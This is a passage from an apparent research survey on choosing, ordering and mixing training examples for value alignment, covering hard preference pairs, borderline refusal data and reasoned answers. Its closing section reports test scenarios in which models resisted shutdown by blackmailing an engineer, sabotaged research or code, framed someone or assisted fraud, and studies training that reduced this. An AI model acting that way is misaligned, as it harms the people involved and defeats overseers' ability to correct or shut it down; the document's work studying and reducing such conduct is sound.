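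On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with these hard pairs beat DPO with a random 10% on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points after correction for length. Each difference is about as large as the sampling error of a single score on 805 questions, so the agreement across datasets matters more than any one result. Hard pairs also matched or beat the full datasets. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, a version of Gao and colleagues' method that kept only 10% of the pairs did no better than the random choice. But Gao and colleagues had kept half of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too few easy pairs reduced performance.

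The result most relevant to values comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested how often reward models scored the right answer above the wrong one on the safety questions in the RewardBench benchmark. Training on the hard 10% of pairs gave the best accuracy on all four datasets. Accuracy was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher than with a random 10%, and 1.4 to 4.3 points higher than with all the pairs.

Their method doesn't match their argument, though. The argument is about gaps near zero, and they describe negative gaps as undesirable because these suggest that the label is reversed. Yet they rank pairs from the most negative gap upwards, so they first pick the pairs whose labels conflict most with the scoring model's output.

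One of their tests suggests that this matters. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, a reward model trained on the hardest 10% got 80.6% of the safety questions right, but one trained on only the hardest 5% got 61.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on about 6,000 hard pairs from UltraFeedback got 76.3%. The most extreme pairs may have trained the model poorly without less extreme ones to balance them.

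### Whether order matters as well

A study that presents pairs from easy to hard and then stops early changes both the order of the pairs and which pairs the model sees. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects by also training on the easy pairs in random order. This worked about as well as sorting them, so most of their gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, found a much larger effect of order. They used preference pairs to train a reward model, then used its scores in RL to train a language model. The pairs came from three sources:

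- For an easy pair, a model wrote one answer under instructions to be good and another under instructions to be bad.
- For a medium pair, one answer came from such instructions and the other was an ordinary answer.
- For a hard pair, both answers were ordinary, and a 70-billion-parameter model decided which was better.

They divided training into four stages, two of them for medium pairs, and then changed the order of the stages without changing the pairs. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model to the starting model.

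| Model and goal | Easy to hard | Stages shuffled | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 92% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 8B, harmlessness | 93% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | 95% | 87% | 82% |

These are large differences, and harmlessness is closer to a value than general answer quality is. But the experiment shuffled whole stages, whereas developers usually mix individual pairs at random. The schedules also differ in how they end as well as how they begin, the same weakness that Edmunds and colleagues found in the earlier study of striped patterns. The easy-to-hard schedule finishes with pairs of ordinary answers, which the reward model has to compare during RL, while the reverse schedule finishes with exaggerated contrasts. The best schedule may have succeeded because its last stage resembled the comparisons made during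 RL.

The mix of easy and hard pairs also mattered. On harmlessness, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 93% with the full curriculum, 88% with only hard pairs, and 85% with an existing method that uses only easy ones. Wibisono and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small share of easy pairs was often enough. The results may differ because pairs made by asking for a good and a bad answer have a cruder contrast than the easiest pairs in an ordinary dataset.

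The measures so far capture only how hard it is to choose between the answers. Li, Geng and colleagues also measured each prompt's complexity by sampling several answers and calculating how much they varied in predictability. On 500 prompts, this measure correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of complexity. It was almost unrelated to the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair (a correlation of 0.12 on UltraFeedback).

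A model trained with ordinary DPO had a win rate 22.2 points higher on simple prompts with clear pairs than on complex prompts with close pairs. When pairs were equally clear, prompt complexity still changed the win rate by up to 15 points, so a long employment dispute can be a difficult prompt for the assistant even if one of the two answers is obviously wrong. Li and colleagues report that curricula using both prompt complexity and the clarity of the pair improved results on general benchmarks in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and that the best curriculum adapted to the model's progress.

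### Why the studies disagree

The studies used "hard" for different things and recommend different shares of the data.

| Study | What makes a pair hard | What the study recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss in models that have not trained on it | The easiest half of UltraFeedback |
| Wibisono and colleagues | A small difference in the oracle's scores | Easier pairs; the easiest 20% are often enough |
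| Pang and colleagues | A small difference between the answers' ratings | DPO on most pairs, SFT on the hardest 12% |
| Qi and colleagues | A small or negative gap in another trained model | The hardest 10% |
| Lin, Li and colleagues | Answers written without instructions to be good or bad | All levels, from easy to hard |

Wrong labels explain part of the harm. Lin, Li and colleagues found that an AI labeller agreed with people less often on pairs where the people were less confident. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs hurt performance more on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on the cleaner dataset. But correcting labels has not helped as much as dropping hard pairs. Besides reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, Gao and colleagues tried reversing only those that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores, and this raised win rates by less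 than a point. The reward model may also be wrong about hard pairs, so this test is weaker than the one with an oracle.

Gao and colleagues found, when they compared model sizes, that larger models can use more of the hard pairs, and Wibisono and colleagues saw the clearest advantage for easy pairs in small models. But size can't explain why Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their DPO experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, about the same size as the models in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, and their reward models were even smaller.

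A better explanation is that the studies define difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues found a clear correlation between the rating difference and the loss-based measure, but Gao and colleagues found that rating differences overlapped so much between easy, medium and hard pairs that they were a poor guide to difficulty. If a pair can be easy by one measure and hard by another, two studies can give opposite advice without disagreeing about any particular pair.

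The definition also explains an apparent conflict with RL, where *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that GRPO worked best when it trained on the problems a model failed most often, with gains of up to 47%. Those problems are hard prompts, but they can still produce easy preference pairs, because each can have one clearly right and one clearly wrong answer.

The share of pairs kept also matters. Gao and colleagues kept half of their largest dataset, which still leaves a wide range of difficulty. Qi and colleagues kept only a tenth, which may teach too little if all the pairs are easy. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, but it fits less well with Wibisono and colleagues' success with the easiest 20%. Nobody seems to have compared the selections using the same models, data and measure of difficulty while varying the share kept.

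### From better answers to better values

Most of these results come from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, benchmarks in which a judge model rates answers to general prompts. A model can score higher by writing more clearly or in a friendlier tone, which doesn't show whether it protects private information.

Gao and colleagues found that training on the easy half of the preference pairs greatly improved judged answer quality but did not consistently improve truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, three of their four models scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower than with ordinary DPO, and the fourth scored 2.9 points higher.

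The safety results from reward models favour hard pairs, and the harmlessness results favour a progression from easy to hard, but neither set of results measures the balance the assistant needs between harmlessness and helpfulness. Scoring the right answer higher is a different skill from giving it, as the swindler's success with the Social Security number showed. Lin, Li and colleagues trained separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness, so a model could have become more harmless just by refusing more often.

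Close pairs may also matter more in value training than in general preference training. A close pair in a general dataset often consists of two answers of similar quality, so it does little harm if the model never learns which is slightly better. But in a privacy dataset, a close pair may involve a request near the boundary, where one answer respects the colleague's privacy and the other violates it. Dropping that pair could remove the only example of where the boundary lies.

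### Sorting the assistant's pairs

Developers should therefore find out why a pair is hard before deciding what to do with it. Suppose the assistant's dataset contains the six pairs below. The Δ values are invented and represent measurements from a version of the assistant that has not trained on these pairs.

| Request | Answer marked as better | Other answer | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
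| Phone number of a public office | Gives the number | Refuses | 3.0 | Keep |
| Threatened woman's address | Refuses | Gives the address | 0.3 | Keep |
| The same address | Gives the address | Refuses | −2.0 | Relabel |
| The same address | Refuses politely | Refuses just as politely | 0.1 | Set aside |
| Colleague's sick leave, for a teammate | Declines | Gives the reason | −0.4 | Check, then keep |
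| Adult patient's diagnosis, for her parents | Withholds it | Gives it | 1.5 | Set aside for now |

If the developers dropped the three pairs with the lowest Δ, they would remove the wrong label and the pair of polite refusals. But they would also lose the sick leave pair, which shows the assistant something it currently gets wrong, and they would keep the diagnosis pair as an easy example even though the annotators split evenly on it.

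Developers should check the pairs with the most negative values first, because a wrong label affects training most there. People who know all the facts should judge these pairs without seeing the original label. If they disagree with the label, as they would for the disclosed address, the developers can correct the pair and use it. If they agree with it, as nine of the ten annotators would for the sick leave, the assistant is wrong and the pair is valuable. Developers should keep the sick-leave pair together with its counterpart, in which the person who processes sick pay asks the same question and gets an answer. Otherwise the assistant might learn never to discuss anyone's leave.

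The developers can drop the two polite refusals, because training on them with DPO would do little good and might make both less likely. If they care about the wording, they can use SFT on the refusal they prefer. They should hold back the diagnosis pair until they have decided what a good answer to a disputed request looks like, because half of the informed annotators would reverse its label.

Some correctly labeled pairs will be too hard for the assistant, such as those that depend on a contract clause it can't follow. The developers can leave these out and try them later with a larger model. They should then remeasure the difficulty of every pair, because Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

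## Setting the share of borderline cases

A dataset can teach a model the wrong category boundary even if every label is correct, because the model also learns what share of the examples lie on each side. It relies on those proportions when it can't tell where a new request belongs. Researchers have measured this best for harmful requests, where a misplaced boundary leads to either harmful answers or over-refusal.

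### How the mix moves the boundary

Suppose a model perceives each request only as a number for how suspicious it looks. Improper requests average m on this scale and proper ones −m, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary training leads the model to refuse whenever a request is more likely to be improper than proper, which is the case above the threshold

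t = ln(share of proper examples / share of improper examples) / (2m).

With equal shares, t is 0, halfway between the two averages. If m is 1 and 90% of the training examples are improper, t falls to −1.1, so the model refuses many requests that look only slightly suspicious. The table gives the resulting errors on new requests.

| Improper share of training examples | Proper requests refused (m = 1) | Improper requests answered (m = 1) | Proper requests refused (m = 2) | Improper requests answered (m = 2) |
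|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| 75% | 33% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 90% | 54% | 2% | 7% | 0.5% |

Changing the shares reduces one error only by increasing the other. Raising m, which makes the two kinds of request easier to tell apart, reduces both errors and makes the shares matter less. If all the examples are improper, the threshold has no lower limit and the model refuses everything. A language model has far more information than one number, but experiments on refusal show the same pattern.

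### Adding harmless look-alikes

Gupta and colleagues counted how often their models failed on disguised harmful prompts, then used the counts to choose examples for SFT. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had answered 2,388 of the prompts harmfully sometimes but not always. They trained it on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. The target for each prompt was one of the model's own acceptable answers, and they used the same target in every run.

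In other runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which the model learned to answer. The look-alikes had the style of the disguised prompts, such as a long role-play set-up, but contained innocent requests. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training examples | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
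|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half of the harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half of the harmful prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than three-quarters of the look-alikes and about a third of the ordinary harmless prompts. Fine-tuning in general can't explain most of this, because the control run raised refusals of look-alikes by only 10 percentage points and barely changed the rest.

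For every 1,000 disguised harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless look-alikes, training on the random half plus look-alikes prevents 36 harmful answers and adds 76 needless refusals compared with the original model, or about 2 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Switching to the hardest half prevents another 28 harmful answers but adds 190 refusals, or about 7 for each. Leaving out the look-alikes prevents 30 more and adds 348 refusals, or about 12 for each. If harmless prompts in this style are ten times as common as harmful ones in real use, these ratios are all ten times as high.

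The mixed runs gave harmful answers more often than the others, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in calling them strictly better. Which run is best depends on how many needless refusals a developer will accept to prevent one harmful answer. For most assistants, 12 is probably too many unless the harm is serious.

The difference between the hardest half and the random half is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half teaches finer distinctions because it includes easier prompts. A simpler possibility is that the easier prompts push the model less towards refusal because it already handled them well. In the easier half, 76% of the prompts had drawn a harmful answer at most 3 times in 64. The model also saw the prompts in different orders, from hardest to easiest in the hardest half and at random in the random half. A smaller model showed the same trade-off, refusing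 66% of look-alikes after mixed training on the hardest half and 52% after mixed training on the random half.

### Pairs that differ in the deciding fact

A look-alike resembles a harmful prompt in style but may have a different topic, so a model can sometimes tell the two apart by topic alone. The two requests in a *matched pair* share a topic and most of their wording but differ in the fact that decides the verdict.

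A simple learner shows why this helps. Suppose the assistant adds up a weight for each feature of a request and withholds the information if the total is high. If all its training examples are questions about sick leave from curious teammates, training raises the weight of every feature they share, including the mention of illness. The assistant then becomes more likely to refuse the person who processes sick pay as well.

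Now add that person's identical question, marked "answer". If the assistant starts out undecided about both, training on the pair changes each weight in proportion to

x_i − x′_i,

where x_i is the value of feature i in the teammate's request and x′_i its value in the other one. The mention of illness has the same value in both, so its changes cancel out. Only the asker's role gains any influence. In terms of the threshold calculation, one-sided examples move t, while matched pairs raise m.

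Some language models have needed this kind of help. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which small changes to the wording of moral scenarios changed their meaning. People's ratings changed accordingly, but the language models' ratings hardly changed, especially those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. For instance, people thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, while the models rated both as unethical. Newer models may do better.

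In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested matched examples directly. They wanted an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same politics. One pair matches a question about a border agency's role in a refugee policy with a request for text condemning the agency as malicious. Where to draw this line is a policy choice, and many assistants would answer both.

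Training on refusals alone again made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In one version, it refused 85% of the targeted requests, up from 9%, but it also refused 74% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark, up from 2%. López-Ávila and colleagues then added the harmless requests from about 5,000 matched pairs to a training set that contained about 32,000 harmful requests. They tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs.

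| Test on new pairs | Without the harmless halves | With the harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model refused about 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. The added examples made up about an eighth of the training set, so developers may not need equal shares from each side of the boundary if the examples on the smaller side are close to it.

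A separate comparison suggests that the closeness of the examples matters as well as their number. A version of the model trained on 5,000 general harmless examples refused 53% of the harmless requests in the new pairs, and 4.6% after López-Ávila and colleagues added 5,000 matched examples. In a second model, refusals fell from 82% to 29%. Part of the improvement could come from the larger total, since the matched examples were added to the general ones. But the first model's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts stayed at 13.2%, as we'd expect if matched examples correct only the boundary they lie on. The assistant would therefore need separate pairs for home addresses, sick leave and any other subject with its own boundary.

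López-Ávila and colleagues had a language model generate pairs that were clear, borderline or mixed cases, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. This split is a reasonable starting point, but they did not compare it with other proportions, and nobody has shown that it is the best.

### How many examples on each side

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the shares more systematically. They built a dataset of only 2,400 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

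They chose the harmful half with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. They looked for requests that together covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length. For the harmless half, a language model rewrote innocent requests to sound more dangerous until a safety filter flagged them. The same model, under separate instructions, checked that they were still harmless. A professional reviewer judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

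Li and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training.

| Training set | Average rate of harmful answers | Average rate of needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless requests | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 harmful requests | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 harmless requests | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 requests of both kinds | 10.8% | 28.5% |

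The half-and-half set did better on both measures than a dataset about a hundred times its size. The share of borderline cases may not be the reason, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. Comparing the three small sets gives better evidence of the share's effect. Among them, one type of error fell as the other rose, as the threshold calculation predicts.

To find the best shares, Li and colleagues kept the number of harmful requests fixed and added different numbers of harmless ones. These are the results with 1,200 harmful requests:

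| Harmless requests added | 0 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless share of the mix | 0% | 33% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 54% |
| Harmful answers | 0.85% | 1.45% | 1.45% | 1.10% | 1.10% | 1.20% |
| Needless refusals | 12.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Li and colleagues chose equal numbers, but most of the benefit came from the first 600 harmless requests. The test for needless refusals had 500 requests, so the difference between 2.8% and 1.4% is only seven requests. The test requests also came from the same sources as the training requests, which makes the error rates lower than on outside benchmarks. Equal shares are a sensible default, but anything from about 40% to 55% might work equally well.

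None of this establishes how many examples should be clear, but another of Li and colleagues' experiments gives a reason to keep some. When their selection method did not correct for length, it tended to pick long requests, many of them disguised. Compared with a random selection, this reduced harmful answers to disguised requests on one benchmark from 24.3% to 16.9%, but raised harmful answers to plainly worded requests from 8.0% to 9.3%. A second benchmark showed the same pattern. The increases are small, but it would be hard to justify a model that handles elaborate tricks and fails on blunt requests.

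### When clear cases become rare

A curriculum that moves from clear cases to borderline ones makes flagrant violations common at first and rare later. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people widen a category when examples of it become rarer.

In Levari and colleagues' simplest experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. The share from the blue end of the range stayed at 50% for one group, but fell to 6% after the first 200 dots for the other. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had not changed. The effect persisted in later experiments when the researchers warned people about it, told them to be consistent or offered them money to be. When blue dots became more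 common instead, people counted fewer shades as blue.

In the experiment closest to value training, people judged whether proposed studies were ethical. Levari and colleagues wrote short proposals for research on human volunteers and had several hundred people rate whether each study should go ahead. They then selected 273 proposals as clearly ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. In the main experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board, and each approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, and the others did not. The result is statistically strong (z = 4.98), but all the students came from a single university.

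Later work found that this effect depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment and analysed results from 51 people, who worked both with and without feedback on their answers. When blue dots became rare, they again widened the category if they had no feedback, but narrowed it if they did. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had worked with feedback first did not widen the category afterwards.

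Expertise may matter too. *Hip fracture or not?* reports that when fractures were rare, novices became more willing to diagnose one and experts became less willing. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found the widening in judgements of which symptoms count as mental illness, but the effects were small.

Value training usually resembles the condition with feedback, because each example comes with a label or a score. The threshold formula therefore predicts narrowing, since a learner that has found violations to be rare needs more evidence before it calls something a violation. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), found this narrowing in a small neural network that processes examples in sequence. When one category made up only a sixth of the test items, the network recognised 61% of them, compared with nearly all the items in the common category.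 If the last stage of the assistant's training consisted mostly of proper requests, leaks would be more likely than excessive caution.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment by Levari and colleagues on a current language model. The nearest evidence concerns language models that judge whether answers are safe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most such judges kept most of their verdicts when given new information about the context. They changed their verdicts more often on cases with unusual wording, which had probably appeared less often in their training. This suggests that their verdicts are rigid, but the study varied the information given about a case, not how common violations were among the cases around it.

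The widening of categories is a more immediate problem for the people who label examples, since they often get no feedback. As the assistant improves, its reviewers will see fewer obvious leaks and may start to mark acceptable answers as violations. Training on those labels would teach the assistant to refuse requests it should answer.

Albrecht and Spektor describe one explanation of the effect, which is that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen recently. If the worst proposals disappear, the ambiguous ones become the worst that people see. In a 2022 study by Levari, the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. Developers could therefore keep adding some flagrant violations to the reviewers' work and tell reviewers how they did on cases with a settled answer. Nobody has tested this on the labelling of training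 data, but it would take little extra work.

### Moving slowly across a boundary

A sequence can also change in severity. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They were less likely to object when the estimates became dishonest gradually than when they became dishonest suddenly. Gino and Bazerman attributed this at least partly to people's failure to notice slow change.

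This result needs an independent replication before developers rely on it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct, which she denies, in four other papers. The experiments by Levari and colleagues do not settle whether the result holds. In one of them, students widened the category "blue" about equally whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly, but the experiment changed how common the dots were, not how bad someone's conduct was.

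If the effect is real, it matters most when nobody marks the point where the verdict changes. A labelled curriculum marks that point, so approaching the boundary slowly from both sides should be safe. Having reviewers label requests in order from harmless to harmful would be riskier, because they might compare each request with the last. Developers can avoid this by showing reviewers the requests in random order.

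Conversations can also cross a boundary gradually. The teammate might ask whether his colleague is in today, then when she will be back, then whether it is serious, and finally what illness she has. Developers could train the assistant on such conversations, with a refusal at the point where the questions go too far, and also include the last question on its own. If the assistant refuses the question on its own but answers it at the end of the conversation, the gradual approach has changed its decision.

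### A mix for the assistant

The table shows one way to divide 1,000 examples for the assistant. Half call for an answer and half for a refusal, in line with the results on equal shares. Of the 1,000, 500 form matched pairs, and the rest are clear cases, disguised requests and look-alikes.

| Kind of example | Number | Right response | What goes wrong with too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and proper: a caller wants a public office's phone number | 150 | Answer | The assistant treats any request for contact details as suspicious |
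| Clear and improper: a man openly says he wants to find the woman he threatened | 150 | Refuse | It resists clever stories but gives in to a blunt request |
| Proper half of a pair: the person who processes sick pay asks why a colleague is on leave | 250 | Answer | It refuses to discuss sick leave with anyone |
| Improper half of a pair: a teammate asks the same question | 250 | Refuse | It explains the absence to anyone at work who asks |
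| Disguised: the man claims to be the woman's brother, but earlier messages reveal who he is | 100 | Refuse | A sympathetic story is enough to get the address |
| Look-alike: the woman, who has proved her identity, urgently asks which address is on file for her | 100 | Answer | It refuses her because her message resembles the man's |

Without any of the matched pairs, the assistant might decide sick-leave requests by tone or topic and make errors in both directions. It would still get the phone number and the openly threatening request right, so a test with only clear cases would not reveal the problem.

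Experiments support the equal division between answers and refusals, but the other numbers are judgements. No study has varied the proportion of clear, borderline and disguised examples while keeping answers and refusals balanced. The diagnosis request is missing because the developers have not yet decided how the assistant should handle disputes.

Equal shares also imply a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose only 5% of real requests are improper, or one for every 19 proper ones. In the threshold calculation, training on equal shares then minimises the total harm from errors if one leak is as bad as 19 needless refusals. That ratio might be right for the address of a woman in danger, but it is too cautious for the date a colleague returns from leave. Developers could use more improper examples for addresses and more proper ones for leave dates, as long as both kinds remain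 well represented.

Developers should count the examples after all filtering, because filters can change the mix without anyone noticing. When López-Ávila and colleagues tried once to generate a refusal for each harmful request, 19.88% yielded no usable refusal and would have dropped out. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. The requests that drop out may well be the hardest ones, so a dataset that starts with the planned share of borderline cases can have too few by the time training begins.

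## Writing the answers to hard cases: verdicts, reasons and disagreement

After developers choose the borderline requests, someone has to write the answers the model will learn to give. If an answer leaves out the fact that decided the verdict, the model has to infer it.

### Two refusals

The teammate's question about sick leave calls for a refusal, and the shortest refusal is a bare verdict:

> I'm sorry, but I can't share that.

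A reasoned answer reaches the same verdict and explains it:

> I can't tell you why she's away. She gave her reason to the people who arrange her leave and sick pay, and I'd only pass it on to someone who needs it for that work. If you're covering for her, your manager can tell you which of her tasks are urgent.

The bare verdict fits many rules, so the assistant could learn from it to refuse any question about illness, any question from a teammate or any question about someone who is absent. The reasoned answer excludes most of these rules because it ties the refusal to what the asker needs the information for. When the person who processes sick pay asks the same question, the same reasoning leads the assistant to disclose the cause, and it can explain why: "It's a back injury. I'm telling you because you need the cause for the sick-pay form."

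The assistant can also learn this from a matched pair of verdicts without reasons, but only if it works out which difference between the two requests mattered. Naming the relevant feature was enough for Pashler and Mozer's students. The best evidence on whether stated reasons help language models comes from attempts to stop models from committing blackmail.

### Declining with more and less reasoning

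Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* introduced tests in which a model works as an agent inside a fictional company and can protect itself or its goal by doing harm. The tests are simulated, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published them. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, with his superiors' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Other tests offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

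Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across these three tests. They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations that closely copied the tests, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. This only reduced the rate to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL worked even less well, probably because that model was bad at evaluating such situations.

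Kutasov and colleagues then improved the answers by giving the assistant extra instructions while it generated them. They deleted these instructions before training. The best set told the assistant to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The resulting answers contained more discussion of ethics, and training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gain.

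Even the weaker answers gave some reasons. In one sample, an assistant that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival AI because this would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. In a sample from the better set, the assistant spends much longer on its obligations. It notes that changing performance data would be falsification, agrees that the comparison with the other system is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. The experiment therefore compares a little reasoning about values with a lot of it. The effect of adding reasons to a bare verdict could be larger or smaller than the effect measured here.

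### Advice about someone else's dilemma

A model that does well after training on near-copies of a test may have learned little beyond the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such near-copies, almost never committed blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted a dataset that did not resemble the tests, so they moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. Claude wrote both sides of these conversations in several steps:

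1. It divided the constitution into sections that different conversations could address.
2. For each section, it invented a situation in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and a fair amount is at stake.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed the message and rewrote it to sound more like a real person, for example by cutting background that nobody would bother to type.
5. It wrote a first answer, under instructions to follow the constitution.
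6. It reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely.

In one of the conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. The present limit is 10% of network capacity. It dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can approve responses. The assistant declines to name a new limit because it doesn't know the grid and the decision belongs to the people who run it, and perhaps to regulators. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures by itself and keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. It also asks whether the approval process could be made faster.

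The table compares the datasets. All the figures are averages over the three tests.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with more reasoning about values, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of near-copies, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
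| Advice, but without step 4 (rewriting the questions) | 2% |
| Advice, but without step 6 (rewriting the answers) | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This result matters more because neither dataset resembled that assessment. After training on the advice, a model in the blackmail test considered five options, rejected the threat as a violation of Kyle's privacy, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

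These results don't show whether hard cases make better training examples than clear ones. Every question in the advice set is a dilemma, and Kutasov and colleagues did not compare hard dilemmas with clear ones or vary the order of the examples. The most informative comparison is between the full pipeline and the version without step 6, because the questions are equally hard in both. Training on the first answers, without step 6, gave a rate of 19%, only slightly better than with no additional training, so hard questions alone evidently weren't enough. Equally careful answers to easy questions might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include them.

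Rewriting could have changed an answer's verdict, explanation or tone, and the experiment doesn't separate these, so the drop from 19% to 1% doesn't measure the value of reasons alone. The advice also differs from the near-copies in more than its reasoning, since the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has no goal of its own to protect. A modest but useful lesson for the assistant that holds personal records is to check each drafted answer to a borderline request against the relevant principle and rewrite it before training.

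The three tests also cover only a small part of what an agent can do wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Explaining the values before giving examples

A model can also get reasons from outside the examples. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In the research test, Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it no longer applied its safety training to the character it was playing.

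To change these expectations, they trained base models on their documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it, then gave them a small amount of general chat training. With enough documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and a narrator explained why the AI acted as it did. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories had to describe the AI's state of mind or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

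In these experiments, the models that remembered the constitution better also committed blackmail less often, which suggests that they had learned to act on it as well as recite it. But they still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Li, Wichers and colleagues, trains a model on documents about the specification before fine-tuning. It gives better evidence about reasons because researchers can change the explanation while keeping the examples the same. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two identical models were fine-tuned on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Beforehand, one had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by pro-American values,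 and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. After fine-tuning, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so they couldn't have produced this difference. A privacy dataset can be just as ambiguous. An assistant trained to keep quiet about a colleague's sick leave could be learning to respect the colleague or to protect the company from complaints. Those two values would make it behave differently when an employee asks to see what the company has recorded about her.

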